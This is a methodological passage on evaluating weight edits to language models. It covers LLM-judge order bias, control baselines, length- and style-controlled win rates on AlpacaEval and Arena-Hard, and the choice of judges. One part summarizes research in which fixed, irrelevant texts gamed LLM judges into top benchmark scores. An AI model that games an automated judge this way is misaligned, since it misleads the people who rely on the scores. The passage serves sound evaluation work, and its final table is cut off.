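In *SWEET*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) edited reasoning models to make them less distracted by irrelevant details in math problems. Their method compares a model's activations on 20 problems with and without such a detail, finds two directions associated with this distraction, and removes one from the output of selected neurons and the other from selected attention heads. The final evaluation excludes both the 20 problems and those used for tuning.

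The researchers scored accuracy against an answer key and used GPT-6 Luna to judge whether the edited models focused less on the distraction. They gave the judge the original and edited models' reasoning on the same problem and required it to choose which devoted a smaller share to the irrelevant detail. They asked in both orders and counted a win only if the judge chose the edited model both times.

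| Edit (500 pairs) | Wins | Losses | Verdict changed with the order | Missing or invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurons only | 258 | 22 | 210 | 10 |
| Attention heads only | 132 | 101 | 254 | 13 |

A judge that guessed at random each time would produce 25% wins, 25% losses and 50% contradictions. The attention-head edit's results are close to that, with 26% wins, 20% losses and 51% contradictions, but the neuron edit's are far from it.

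Judging the answers in only one order could have greatly changed the attention-head edit's win rate. If all 254 contradictions came from the judge preferring the same position, the edit would have won 79% of the time with its answer always in that position and 27% with its answer always in the other. This is the extreme case, but results from a single order would not show whether it had occurred.

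Win rates also depend on how a paper counts contradictions. The neuron edit's win rate is 74% if they count as ties and 92% if they are excluded. Fu and colleagues published all the counts, so a reader can calculate either figure.

A plain text search supports the judge's verdicts. The share of responses that repeated wording from the irrelevant detail fell from 63.9% to 14.4% with the neuron edit, but only to 63.5% with the attention-head edit. Claude Haiku 5.5 and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, judging the same pairs, also gave both edits more wins than losses, but the neuron edit's loss rate rose from 4% with the original judge to 10% with Haiku and 21% with DeepSeek.

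### Random changes and plain instructions

An edit can pass all these tests even if its gain has an ordinary cause. To check for this, a developer can compare the edit with controls, which are alternatives expected to work less well. If a control does nearly as well, the edit deserves less credit for the gain.

A random edit of equal size tests whether the choice of weights matters. When Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues deleted random weights of the same magnitude as the ones their method selects, the rate of lying changed by 0.3 points. Deleting the selected weights cut the rate by 13.5 to 22.2 points, depending on the prompts used to select them.

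A random control has to change as many weights as the edit it is compared with. *A Bias in Disguise* (Syed, 2026) shows why, using edits that do involve training. Syed trained small subsets of the weights in Qwen3.5-0.8B, a model that tends to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens, and measured accuracy on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. The unedited model scored 15.4% with a limit of 4,096 tokens. Training 1,398 well-chosen weights raised this to 42.9%, while training 1,398 random ones gave 16.3%. With 139,750 weights, random ones reached 43.4% and chosen ones 45.5%, so the choice of weights explained very little of the gain at that size.

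The simplest control is to give the original model a plain instruction, such as telling it to answer in detail when the edit makes answers longer. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues built a second edit to reduce sexist answers to prompts that ask for them. The edit lowered the average share of sexist answers from 57.9% to 24.3%. Telling the unedited models to be fair and avoid sexist content lowered it to 30.2%, so this one-sentence instruction achieved about four-fifths of the edit's reduction. Using both lowered it to 11.9%, which suggests that the edit does something the instruction does not.

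A simple limit on reasoning also achieves most of SWEET's accuracy gain. Across five models, the full edit raised average accuracy on problems with a distraction from 53.7% to 65.5%. Cutting off the original models' reasoning after 4,096 tokens and asking for the answer raised it to 62.4%, about three-quarters of the gain. The edit still did better than this limit and three other methods for curbing long reasoning, so the remaining three points probably reflect something other than shorter reasoning.

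### An agent's edit and a thinking switch

In November 2026 Takehi and colleagues at MIT described how an AI agent, GPT-6 Astra, had edited Qwen3.5-0.8B with no training. The agent could read and change the weights and had a budget of forward passes on practice problems. It found a direction in the activations that distinguished repetitive text from normal text, and changed 64 columns in each of two weight matrices, 131,072 weights in all or 0.016% of the model:

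$$W' = W - 6\,u u^{\top} W$$

Here $u$ is the direction, a unit vector, and $W$ contains the selected columns. The edit multiplies the component of these columns along $u$ by −5, which reverses and amplifies it. Accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 7.9% to 48.1%.

The model's low starting score on MATH-500 came mostly from unfinished answers. With its thinking mode on, the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, and in 93% of attempts it repeated itself until it hit the limit of 32,768 tokens. Almost all the answers it did finish were right. Takehi and colleagues wrote that the edit "lets the model finish answers it could already work out".

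In *Steering Out of the Loop*, Yang, Wang and Bai (2026) tested how much of the gain the unedited model could get from other settings. They rebuilt the edit exactly and measured a rise from 7.6% to 51.7%.

| Setting, MATH-500 | Accuracy | Answers finished | Tokens per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited model | 7.6% | 7.1% | 30,900 |
| Instruction to stop repeating | 7.9% | 7.1% | 30,800 |
| Temperature 1.0 instead of 0.6 | 17.6% | 18.0% | 29,600 |
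| Repetition penalty | 22.8% | 25.0% | 27,000 |
| Reasoning cut off at 8,192 tokens | 33.4% | 34.2% | 10,900 |
| Bonus for the token that ends reasoning | 39.6% | 47.5% | 18,800 |
| Thinking mode off | 48.6% | 85.9% | 8,300 |
| Agent's edit | 51.7% | 69.1% | 21,900 |

Turning off thinking mode recovers 41.0 points of the 44.1-point gain, or 93%. It recovers 82% of the gain on GSM8K's grade-school problems and 56% on MMLU-Pro's math questions. Telling the model to stop repeating itself has almost no effect, so anyone who tried only that control would have credited the edit with the whole gain. The original comparison also ran the model at a temperature of 0.6, although the model's developers recommend 1.0.

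The edited model gets far more answers right on MATH-500, and because the benchmark has an answer key, this improvement didn't come from fooling a judge. But the gain doesn't show that the agent taught the model mathematics, and most of it can be achieved without editing weights.

Yang and colleagues also looked for problems that only the edited model could solve. On 426 of the 500 problems, the unedited model ran out of tokens in all four attempts. They had the unedited model answer each of these 32 times under eight changes to its decoding, and found at least one correct answer to 325. Those 325 problems account for 97.7% of the edited model's correct answers on the 426. Of the other 101, the edited model solved 36 in 32 attempts at each, while the unedited model with thinking off solved 55 in 32 new attempts.

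This test can miss a real gain in what the model can do. Versions of the small model trained on a larger model's solutions should have learned something new, but like the agent's edit, they did not beat the thinking-off result on MATH-500. They did beat it on GSM8K, where the agent's edit again scored below it.

The edit still makes a single answer more reliable. It beats the best alternative setting by 3.1 points on MATH-500, 9.3 on GSM8K and 8.6 on MMLU-Pro math when unfinished answers count as wrong. The MATH-500 lead is smaller than the 3.6-point gap between the two teams' runs of the same edit, so it is weaker evidence than the other two. The edited model uses 2.6 times as many tokens as the thinking-off setting on MATH-500 and 7.8 times as many on GSM8K. A majority vote over four short thinking-off answers uses fewer tokens than one answer from the edited model. The vote scores 56.1%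 on MATH-500 and roughly ties with the edited model on GSM8K, but the edited model beats it by 5.5 points on MMLU-Pro math.

Syed found another sign that the agent's edit does more than stop the loops. Adding a trained edit at half strength to it raised MATH-500 accuracy from 52.1% to 62.2%. The trained edit alone scored 46.7%. But the agent's edit relies on long answers, and its score drops to 6.7% if only answers finished within 4,096 tokens count.

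In *Same Fix, Different Weights*, Kundu (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 edit the same small model. Claude found different edits, which raised MATH-500 accuracy from 6.7% to as much as 58.1%. They rescaled the model's last layer, which has the same effect as raising the temperature, and changed how readily the model writes "Wait" or ends its reasoning. Rescaling alone raised accuracy to 21–22%, about a third of the full gain, but it produced nearly all of the gain on IFEval, a test of following formatting instructions. Kundu also had Claude edit Gemma 3 270M, which rarely gets stuck in loops, and no edit helped.

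### Costs elsewhere

The usability checks in the study of instructed lying did not prevent damage to other abilities. The chosen edits lowered accuracy on MMLU by 3.4 points on average and by 8.4 on Llama 3.1 8B. They lowered IFEval scores by 6.2 points on average and by 12.0 on Phi-4-mini, where the share of correct responses fell from 65.4% to 53.4%. This damage had barely showed in perplexity on ordinary text. A system prompt calling for honesty lowered scores by only 1.3 points on MMLU and 0.3 on IFEval.

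The size of the MMLU loss depends on which questions are included. On questions that the unedited model had answered correctly, accuracy fell by an average of 12.9 points. Accuracy on those questions cannot rise, because they exclude every question that the edit might have fixed, so 3.4 points is the fairer figure for the loss in overall accuracy.

Some of the damage is to behaviour close to what the edit targets. On four models, compliance with legitimate requests for false statements, such as fiction and role-play, fell by 8 to 29 points. The edited models mostly corrected the falsehood instead of writing what the user asked for, which would count as a success on a benchmark of instructed lying.

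Averages over several models can hide a loss on one of them. SWEET raised accuracy on undisturbed problems by an average of 2 points across five models, but Qwen3-4B's accuracy fell from 76.7% to 74.0%. On 90 problems from AIME, a hard mathematics competition, it fell from 54.4% to 40.0%.

Limiting side effects can also change how methods compare. Ebrahimpour-Boroojeny and colleagues repeated their selection, this time allowing MMLU accuracy to fall by no more than 5 points on the validation half. On Llama 3.1 8B, their edit and activation steering had each lost more than 8 MMLU points at their original settings. With the limit, the edit's lead over the best alternative on that model grew from 0.4 points to 14.6.

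## Measuring the gain under length and style control

Many training-free edits make answers longer, and many judges favour longer answers. A developer therefore needs to estimate how much of the gain would remain if length gave neither side an advantage. AlpacaEval reports a length-controlled win rate for this purpose, next to its ordinary win rate. For ExPO, the weight extrapolation method, about half of the average gain across twelve public models remains under length control.

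### The length-controlled win rate

Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts on a model's 805 answers. The predicted chance that the judge prefers the model's answer to prompt $x$ is

$$p_x = \sigma\!\left(\theta + \phi\,\tanh\frac{\Delta L_x}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

As before, $\sigma$ turns a number into a probability. $\theta$ is the model's general strength against the baseline. $\Delta L_x$ is the length of the model's answer to prompt $x$ minus that of the baseline answer, and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. $\phi$ measures how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. $\gamma_x$ measures how easy the baseline answer to $x$ is to beat, and $\psi$ measures how much that matters for this model.

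The tanh function makes extra length count for less and less. Its value is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline answer and 0.96 for an answer two standard deviations longer, and it never exceeds 1.

The prompt difficulties $\gamma_x$ come from a single fit over all the models on the leaderboard. The other three numbers come from a separate fit for each model, so adding a new model leaves the existing results unchanged. The last step sets the length term to zero and averages over the prompts:

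$$\text{length-controlled win rate} = 100 \cdot \mathbb{E}_x\!\left[\sigma(\theta + \psi\,\gamma_x)\right]$$

The result reads like an ordinary win rate, with 50% meaning level with the baseline.

An invented example has two prompts, one easier ($\gamma = 0.5$) and one harder ($\gamma = -0.5$), with $\psi = 1$. The original model has $\theta = -0.5$, and its answers are the same length as the baseline answers. The edited model is slightly better, with $\theta = -0.3$, but its answers are one standard deviation longer. With $\phi = 0.6$, the extra length adds 0.6 × 0.76, or 0.46. On the easier prompt, the total is −0.3 + 0.46 + 0.5 = 0.66, which gives a 65.9% chance of winning.

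| | Easier prompt | Harder prompt | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 50.0% | 26.9% | 38.4% |
| Edited model, raw | 65.9% | 41.5% | 53.7% |
| Edited model, length term at zero | 55.0% | 31.0% | 43.0% |

The raw gain is about 15 points, and less than 5 of them remain after the correction.

The estimate depends on $\phi$, which the regression can fit only from variation between prompts. If the edited model wins more often on prompts where its answer is unusually long, the regression attributes the extra wins to length. But its answers to those prompts may also have more useful content.

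An edit that lengthens every answer by a similar, large amount causes the opposite problem. The length feature is then close to 1 on every prompt, so the regression can hardly separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues add a small penalty on $\phi$, which would tend to shift the estimated gain from length to strength. Answer lengths usually vary enough for a real edit to avoid this extreme, but a developer can easily check by plotting the length differences.

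### Brief and detailed answers from the same model

To test the correction, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues told six models either to be as concise as possible while giving all the necessary information, or to answer in as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate, concise → detailed | Raw swing | Controlled win rate, concise → detailed | Controlled swing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 → 64.3 | 41.4 | 41.9 → 51.6 | 9.7 |
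| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 → 24.6 | 10.9 | 23.0 → 23.2 | 0.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 → 23.2 | 13.8 | 21.6 → 33.8 | 12.2 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 → 24.4 | 15.2 | 18.2 → 30.3 | 12.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 → 12.8 | 5.4 | 15.8 → 22.0 | 6.2 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 → 2.9 | 0.9 | 4.5 → 6.8 | 2.3 |

GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate varies by 41.4 points, while its length-controlled win rate varies by 9.7. When Claude 2.1 gives detailed answers and GPT-4 Turbo gives concise ones, Claude has the higher raw win rate, 24.4% to 22.9%, but trails by more than 11 points with length control.

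The improvement is less consistent across models than the GPT-4 Turbo row suggests. Claude 2.1's swing falls only from 15.2 to 12.1 points, and GPT-3.5 Turbo's rises slightly, from 5.4 to 6.2. The swings do shrink relative to each model's own win rate, and the average relative spread falls from about 25% to 10%. But someone who edits Claude 2.1's instructions to ask for detail could still raise its controlled win rate from 25.3% to 30.3%, and some of that gain may be deserved.

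Length control also reorders the leaderboard. A seven-billion-parameter Mistral model from Snorkel, with best-of-16 sampling, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 23.6% for GPT-4, but its answers were on average 28% longer than the baseline answers. Length control lowers its rate to 30.0% and raises GPT-4's to 38.1%. Across 38 models, it raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. The evidence for that improvement is suggestive (p = 0.07) and concerns the order of very different models, so we can infer little from it about how accurately length control measures a three-point gain from an edit.

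### ExPO's results with length control

Zheng, Wang and colleagues report both win rates for all twelve public models, which makes ExPO a good test case. They chose the edit strengths using a reward model on separate prompts. The table gives the gains from the revised paper, in percentage points for the win rates and grade points for MT-Bench.

| Model | Edit strength | Raw gain | Controlled gain | Share remaining | MT-Bench change |
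|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM2 20B | 0.5 | 10.1 | 2.4 | 24% | 0.13 |
| InternLM2 7B | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.4 | 58% | 0.08 |
| Tülu 2 70B | 0.5 | 7.6 | 4.5 | 59% | 0.24 |
| Tülu 2 13B | 0.5 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 49% | 0.26 |
| Snorkel 7B | 0.3 | 4.1 | 2.4 | 59% | 0.07 |
| Zephyr 7B alpha | 0.3 | 3.8 | 3.6 | 95% | 0.02 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.3 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 51% | 0.37 |
| Starling 7B alpha | 0.2 | 3.2 | 1.2 | 38% | 0.09 |
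| Starling 7B beta | 0.5 | 3.0 | 0.7 | 23% | 0.08 |
| Tülu 2 7B | 0.5 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 50% | 0.03 |
| InternLM2 1.8B | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.3 | 20% | 0.08 |
| Zephyr 7B beta | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.8 | 89% | 0.04 |
| Average | | 4.4 | 2.1 | 49% | 0.12 |

Controlling for length and style cuts the average gain roughly in half, from 4.4 points to 2.1. All twelve controlled gains are positive, and their average has a standard error of about 0.4 if the models are independent. The models share the same prompts and judge, so the real uncertainty is probably larger, but such a consistent result is unlikely to be luck. For a single model, a controlled gain of 0.3 or 0.7 points could easily be noise.

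InternLM2 20B shows how misleading a raw win rate can be. The edit raised its raw rate from 36.1% to 46.2%, the largest raw gain in the table, but raised its controlled rate only from 24.9% to 27.2%. Before the edit, the raw rate was already 11.2 points above the controlled rate, a sign that length was helping the model against the baseline. The edit widened that gap to 19.0 points, which accounts for most of the raw gain.

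Length was a disadvantage for Zephyr 7B alpha. Its raw rate was 3.3 points below its controlled rate before the edit and 3.0 points below afterwards, so length explains almost none of its gain. Zephyr 7B alpha has a larger controlled gain than InternLM2 20B, although InternLM2 20B's raw gain is far larger.

Stronger edits seem to have mostly made responses longer. The seven models edited at a strength of 0.5 gained 5.3 raw points on average, and the other five gained 3.1. The two groups' controlled gains were almost the same, at 2.3 and 2.0 points. The groups contain different models, so the comparison is loose. A sweep that reported the raw and controlled rates at every strength for one model would be much better evidence.

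The MT-Bench gains are small. Eight of the twelve are below 0.1, and raising thirteen of the 160 grades by one point would produce a gain of 0.08. MT-Bench has no length control either. The gain of "up to 0.66" quoted for ExPO is out of date. It comes from the original preprint's result for InternLM2 7B. The revised version raises the unedited model's score from 7.14 to 7.72, which reduces the gain to 0.08.

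The preprint also reports results for copies of Zephyr trained on only part of the preference data. ExPO raised the raw score of the copy trained on 20% of the data from 8.6% to 22.7%, and its length-controlled score from 12.9% to 21.3%. The fully trained model scored 14.7% raw and 17.3% with length control. The partly trained model with ExPO therefore still beats the fully trained one under length control, although its lead shrinks from 8 points to 4.

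### Why extrapolation makes answers longer

Preference data often favours longer answers. In UltraFeedback, which was used to train these Zephyr models, the preferred answers average 319 tokens and the rejected ones 277. A model trained on such pairs learns to write somewhat longer answers, along with whatever else made the preferred ones better. ExPO enlarges the weight change from this training, so it amplifies both effects.

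Zheng, Wang and colleagues measured answer length before and after the edit on UltraFeedback's development prompts. In their default setup, a copy of Zephyr that had completed 20% of its training steps went from 294 tokens per answer to 567.

| Training of the copy | Tokens, before and after | Reward, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| AdaGrad optimizer | 246 → 603 | 3.42 → 6.25 |
| Default | 294 → 567 | 4.37 → 6.08 |
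| Higher learning rate | 374 → 495 | 5.20 → 5.54 |
| Highest learning rate | 365 → 434 | 5.33 → 5.52 |
| RMSprop optimizer | 344 → 381 | 4.88 → 5.08 |
| Two passes over the data | 338 → 362 | 4.93 → 5.06 |

The copies rank in almost exactly the same order by increase in answer length as by gain in reward. Either the reward model rewards length itself, or the better answers needed more words, and these figures don't show which.

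The copies trained with higher learning rates or more passes already wrote longer answers before the edit, and they gained less from it. Zheng, Wang and colleagues conclude that further training teaches a model more of the length bias in its data, which makes the direction less useful for extrapolation. The earlier experiment, which trained the model first on pairs with the largest length differences, supports this conclusion more directly because it changed only the order of the data. The comparison in the table is weaker evidence because those copies had probably also moved further from their starting weights, where the straight-line approximation no longer holds.

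### Baseline answers of matching length

Another way to control for length is to compare answers that are about equally long. Hu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, built a version of AlpacaEval called AdapAlpaca that does this. For the baseline, GPT-4 Turbo answered every prompt five times, once in each 200-word band from 0 to 1,000 words. The judge then compares a model's answer with the baseline answer from the same band.

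They also collected human verdicts, which can be used to check the length-controlled win rate. The edits were three instructions to GPT-4 Turbo. One asked for brief answers, another for detailed ones, and the third for a "richly detailed" response in which every part is relevant and logical.

| Instruction | Raw, judge | Raw, people | Length-controlled, judge | Length-matched, judge | Length-matched, people |
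|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 16.0% | 10.8% | 35.2% | 28.4% | 29.6% |
| Detailed | 65.8% | 61.6% | 54.1% | 55.4% | 56.0% |
| Detailed, relevant, logical | 70.2% | 66.7% | 49.4% | 57.8% | 58.9% |

The third instruction gained 20 points in raw win rate, none in length-controlled win rate, and about 8 in the length-matched comparison. People who compared answers of similar length preferred the edited model 58.9% of the time, so the length-control regression had removed a real improvement of about 9 points.

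Hu and colleagues instead compare the length-controlled rate with human verdicts on answers of unequal length, and conclude that the rate is badly misaligned. This is a little unfair, because the controlled rate estimates the result at equal length and should be compared with the length-matched human verdicts. Compared with those, it was 5.6 points too high for brief answers, 1.9 too low for detailed ones and 9.5 too low for the third instruction.

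Length matching also has faults. The bands are so wide that a 40-word answer can be compared with a 190-word baseline answer, which may be why brief answers did so badly even in the matched comparison. The baseline answers also change with length. If GPT-4 Turbo pads its answer to reach 800 words, that answer is worse and the edited model wins more often. Length matching also needs five baseline answers to every prompt, while the regression needs only data that AlpacaEval already has.

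Hu and colleagues applied both versions of the benchmark to ordinary preference training, using the Tülu 2 models. The raw gains were 4.7, 6.5 and 8.3 points for the 7B, 13B and 70B models, and the length-matched gains were 3.2, 5.1 and 7.0, so 68% to 84% of the gain remained. ExPO extends that training for the same three models, and 49% to 59% of its gain remained under length control. The two measures differ too much for a firm conclusion, but ExPO's lower share is consistent with the idea that pushing past the trained weights adds proportionally more length.

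Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues considered a simpler form of matching, which averages the win rate on prompts where the model's answer is longer than the baseline answer with the win rate on prompts where it is shorter. This works badly when an edit lengthens nearly every answer, because the second group then contains very few prompts but still counts for half the result, so a few lucky verdicts can distort it.

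### Controlling length and formatting together

An edit can also raise a model's score by making it use more headings and bullet lists, and a correction for length alone misses this if the answers don't get longer. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced a broader correction, called style control, for the human votes on Chatbot Arena. Arena-Hard 2.0 offers the same kind of correction for an LLM judge's verdicts.

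It starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a ranking. Each model $m$ has a strength $\beta_m$, and its chance of beating another model depends only on the difference between their strengths. Li, Chiang and colleagues already used this model to compute Arena-Hard scores against the fixed baseline. Style control adds a term for the visible differences between the two answers:

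$$\Pr(A \text{ beats } B) = \sigma\!\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \mathbf{c}\cdot\mathbf{z}\right)$$

The vector $\mathbf{z}$ holds four features: length in tokens and the numbers of headings, bold phrases and lists. The coefficients $\mathbf{c}$ measure how strongly each feature affects the verdicts. They are fitted jointly with the strengths, so the strengths compare two answers as if they matched on all four features.

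Each feature is a relative difference, which the method then normalizes:

$$z = \frac{f_A - f_B}{f_A + f_B}$$

Answers of 520 and 500 tokens differ by 0.02 on this scale, and answers of 40 and 20 tokens differ by 0.33. AlpacaEval's formula would treat both pairs alike because each differs by 20 tokens. The ratio works well for length but is crude for formatting, because comparing one bold phrase with none gives 1, the maximum, and so does comparing thirty with none.

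In the regression on human votes, length had a coefficient of 0.249, and the three formatting features had coefficients between 0.019 and 0.031. When length was left out, the formatting coefficients rose to between 0.044 and 0.111. Longer answers tend to contain more formatting, so a regression that includes only one of the two attributes part of the other's effect to it. An LLM judge may weight length and formatting quite differently from human voters. LMArena's *Arena-Rank* made public ranking code that includes the extended model, so a developer can add further features.

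Arena-Hard's style control uses the same style coefficients for all models in the fit, whereas AlpacaEval estimates a separate length effect for each model. Sharing makes the coefficients more stable when there are many models. But adding other models to the fit can change an edited model's controlled score, so a paper that reports style-controlled Arena-Hard scores needs to list the models it included.

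### Real quality that comes with length

Neither regression distinguishes padding from useful content. LMSYS gives the example of an answer that is both longer and better because it sets out its reasoning step by step. If an edit makes a model explain its reasoning, the regression may attribute part of the improvement to length and remove it. This probably happened with the third instruction in the study by Hu and colleagues.

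Another of their experiments suggests that GPT-4 Turbo, the usual AlpacaEval judge, favors longer answers more for their added information than for their length. When they repeated GPT-4 Turbo's own answer three times, the longer version lost to the original more often than it won. Answers padded with broad, unrelated detail also lost. With this judge, much of the length effect that the regression estimates may be an effect of information.

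Length also matters for the scorers that choose an edit. Hu and colleagues gave ten public reward models brief, ordinary and detailed GPT-4 answers, and all ten scored the detailed answers highest and the brief ones lowest. A sweep that uses such a reward model will favour edits that add detail. People in the same study also preferred detailed answers, so the reward models weren't simply wrong.

A more direct test is to make the answers shorter and see whether the gain survives. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (Weng, Bi and colleagues, 2026) did this with reinforcement learning, using a reward model to score the answers. It gave a bonus for brevity only to answers that scored above the average for their prompt. Compared with the same training without it, the bonus shortened Qwen3-4B's responses by 32%, from 4,207 tokens to 2,845, and left its average benchmark score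 about the same, at 32.3 with the bonus and 32.0 without. For GLM-4.7-Flash the scores were 60.0 and 60.3. Two other ways of discouraging length kept only 68% to 76% of the gain from training.

So much of the added length did not raise the scores, and how a developer removes it matters. But the token counts include the models' hidden reasoning, so the answers the judge read may have shrunk by more or less than a third.

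The gain came entirely from Arena-Hard's two prompt sets, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. But on IFBench, a test of following precise instructions, training without the bonus lowered GLM-4.7-Flash's score from 53.0 to 40.1 and Qwen3-4B's from 29.2 to 26.9. Shortening the responses preserved the judge's preference but did not reverse the loss in instruction-following.

### Features outside the regression

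Length control does not correct for a judge's preferences that have no term in its formula. A steering vector that makes a model sound more confident, or agree with the user more readily, can change a judge's verdict without making the response longer. Style control removes the effect of headings, bold text and lists but not of tone. Both methods allow extra terms, such as the count of refusal-related words that LMSYS suggests, but someone must first suspect that a feature matters and find a way to measure it.

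The 2.1 points that remain for ExPO are therefore an estimate. They may be too high because they include the judge's preference for some tone that preference training taught and extrapolation strengthened, or too low because they leave out credit for useful detail in the longer answers.

### Short failures and constant answers

The correction can also raise a score that should be low. Suppose a model's answers are good when they are about as long as the baseline's and useless when they are very short. The regression attributes the short answers' losses to their length and predicts a high win rate at equal length.

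Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues tried this deliberately. They cut GPT-4's answers down to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and similar in length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the controlled rate was 25.9% without the penalty on $\phi$ and 12.2% with it. The penalty removes more than half of the false gain, but the controlled rate is still over three times the raw one.

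An edit could accidentally produce a milder version of this pattern. If a steered model stops early or gives a one-line refusal on the prompts it handles worst, its controlled win rate may overstate the quality of its answers. When the controlled rate rises while the raw rate falls, the shortest answers are worth reading to check for this.

*Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports the most extreme result. The best of its fixed texts, which had nothing to do with the prompts, earned a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, 83.0 on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench. The best verified models at the time scored 57.5%, 82.6 and 8.96. Because the text was short, length control raised its AlpacaEval win rate from 76.9% to 86.5%. A simpler version of the text rose from 59.5% to 76.8%.

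An ordinary sweep over edit strengths is very unlikely to produce such a text. The result matters more for claims from people who want a high rank and for automated searches that can try thousands of outputs against one judge. It also shows that a model can get a high controlled win rate without answering the questions.

AlpacaEval's maintainers do not appear to have published a reply or a specific defence. The penalty on $\phi$ predates the attack and addresses only truncated answers. Arena-Hard has since changed its prompts, baseline answers and judges, and added style control. But style control corrects for length and formatting, and a text that confuses the judge relies on neither. Newer judges may well resist the original texts, which Zheng, Pang and colleagues tuned against a 2023 version of GPT-4 Turbo. Reading ten of the model's answers would expose the attack, whichever judge produced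 the score.

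## Scoring the edited model with other judges

Controlling for length and style corrects only for features that someone has thought to measure. A second judge is a broader check because it weighs tone, detail and layout somewhat differently from the first. It also takes little extra work, since the developer can reuse the existing answers and repeat only the judging.

### Changing only the judge

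The developer gives the new judge the stored answers of both the original and the edited model, on prompts that weren't used to choose the edit. The baseline answers, the judge's instructions and the order of the answers stay the same. If the developer generated new answers, a difference in scores could reflect chance differences in the text as well as the change of judge. New instructions can move a score by several points on their own, as Yorke found on Arena-Hard.

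The new judge should come from a different family (a different developer's line of models) than the judge that chose the edit. It should also be unrelated to the edited model and to any model whose labels or answers shaped the edit. For example, OpenAI's models are poor choices for judging a weight extrapolation of Zephyr, because GPT-4 labeled the data used in Zephyr's preference training.

The developer should name the judges before seeing any results, because trying six and reporting the most favourable adds another round of selection. A developer who adjusts the edit after seeing the second judge's verdicts needs a third judge for the final test.

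Two mechanical faults, both caused by length limits, can make judges appear to have different preferences. In a pilot study, Ayyagari could not extract a verdict from about 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's replies because they reached the length limit before stating one. Enforcing a fixed output format almost eliminated the problem. In the main study, about 13% of the Arena-Hard answers were cut off at 2,048 tokens, and judges may differ in how harshly they treat an unfinished answer. An edit that makes answers longer will cause more of them to be cut off.

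The number to report for each judge is the edited model's score minus the original's, because raw scores from different judges are not comparable. On identical MT-Bench answers from ten models, Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average of 9.58 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave 7.64. Someone who graded the original with Claude and the edited version with Gemini would find a gain of almost two points even if the edit did nothing.

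Results should list each judge's gain before any average. Gains of 8 and −2 points average to 3, which looks like a modest success but hides that one judge scored the edited model lower than the original.

To see whether two judges really differ, compare them prompt by prompt. Let $g_i^{(j)}$ be the edited model's result on prompt $i$ minus the original's, under judge $j$, with a win over the baseline worth 1, a tie ½ and a loss 0. The difference between the judges and its standard error are

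$$D = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(g_i^{(1)} - g_i^{(2)}\right), \qquad \mathrm{SE}(D) = \frac{s}{\sqrt{N}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the terms in the sum. If $s$ is 0.5, then 805 prompts give a standard error of about 1.8 points. A gain that falls from 6 points to 4 could easily be the same gain, while a fall from 6 to 0 could not.

### What agreement and disagreement mean

A winning edit should lose some of its gain under any new judge. In the earlier worked example, a six-point gain was likely to fall to 3.1 points with the same judge on fresh prompts and to 2.0 with a second judge. The fair comparison between the judges is 3.1 against 2.0, because the drop from 6 to 3.1 is due to luck and is expected even with the same judge.

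If the gain stays about the same size, preferences specific to the first judge ($P_j$) explain little of it, though bias shared by the judges ($S$) still might. If the gain reverses, the first judge probably rewarded something that the second penalizes. The quickest way to identify it is to read the answers on which the two judges picked opposite winners.

A gain that merely disappears under a second judge is harder to interpret, because that judge may be unable to tell the two models apart. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie et al., 2026) tested judges from four families of open models on pairs of answers, showing each pair in both orders. On average, the judge picked a different winner after the swap in 55.4% of pairs, and the Gemma 2 judge did so in 78.8%.

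Those rates are worse than guessing would produce. If a judge picks its preferred answer with probability $p$ each time, independently, it contradicts itself with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is at most one half. A rate of 78.8% means the judge mostly chooses by the order of the answers.

Contradictory verdicts count as ties, so they pull every result toward 50%. If the edited model wins 70% of the comparisons in which a judge is consistent, its win rate is 68% with a judge that contradicts itself on 10% of pairs, but 54.2% with one that does so on 78.8%. The gain over 50% is 18 points with the first judge and about 4 with the second, even though both have the same preference.

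A developer can check whether a judge is able to distinguish between models by including a comparison with a known result, such as the original model against a much weaker one. If the judge cannot separate those two, its scores for the edited model are not evidence of whether the edit helped.

### How far judges agree on rankings

Ayyagari's main study isolates the effect of changing the judge by having Gemini 2.5 Pro and three Claude models (Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 4.6) judge the same stored answers from ten models. Each judge repeated the whole evaluation ten times at temperature zero, except that Sonnet 4.6 did not finish AlpacaEval.

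The flip rate is the chance that two runs of one judge give different verdicts on the same comparison. It ranged from 0.13% for Haiku on Arena-Hard to 9.7% for Sonnet 4.5 on AlpacaEval, with Gemini at about 5% on both. The true rates may be higher, because the platform could have returned some stored replies. The flip rate measures only consistency, so Haiku's low rate doesn't make it the best judge. Flips rarely affected the totals much, and no model went from beating the baseline to losing to it between runs of the same judge.

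Differences between judges were larger. Ayyagari compared their rankings with Kendall's $\tau$, which is 1 for identical rankings and −1 for opposite ones. The share of model pairs that two judges put in opposite order is $(1-\tau)/2$.

| Judges | $\tau$, Arena-Hard | $\tau$, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|
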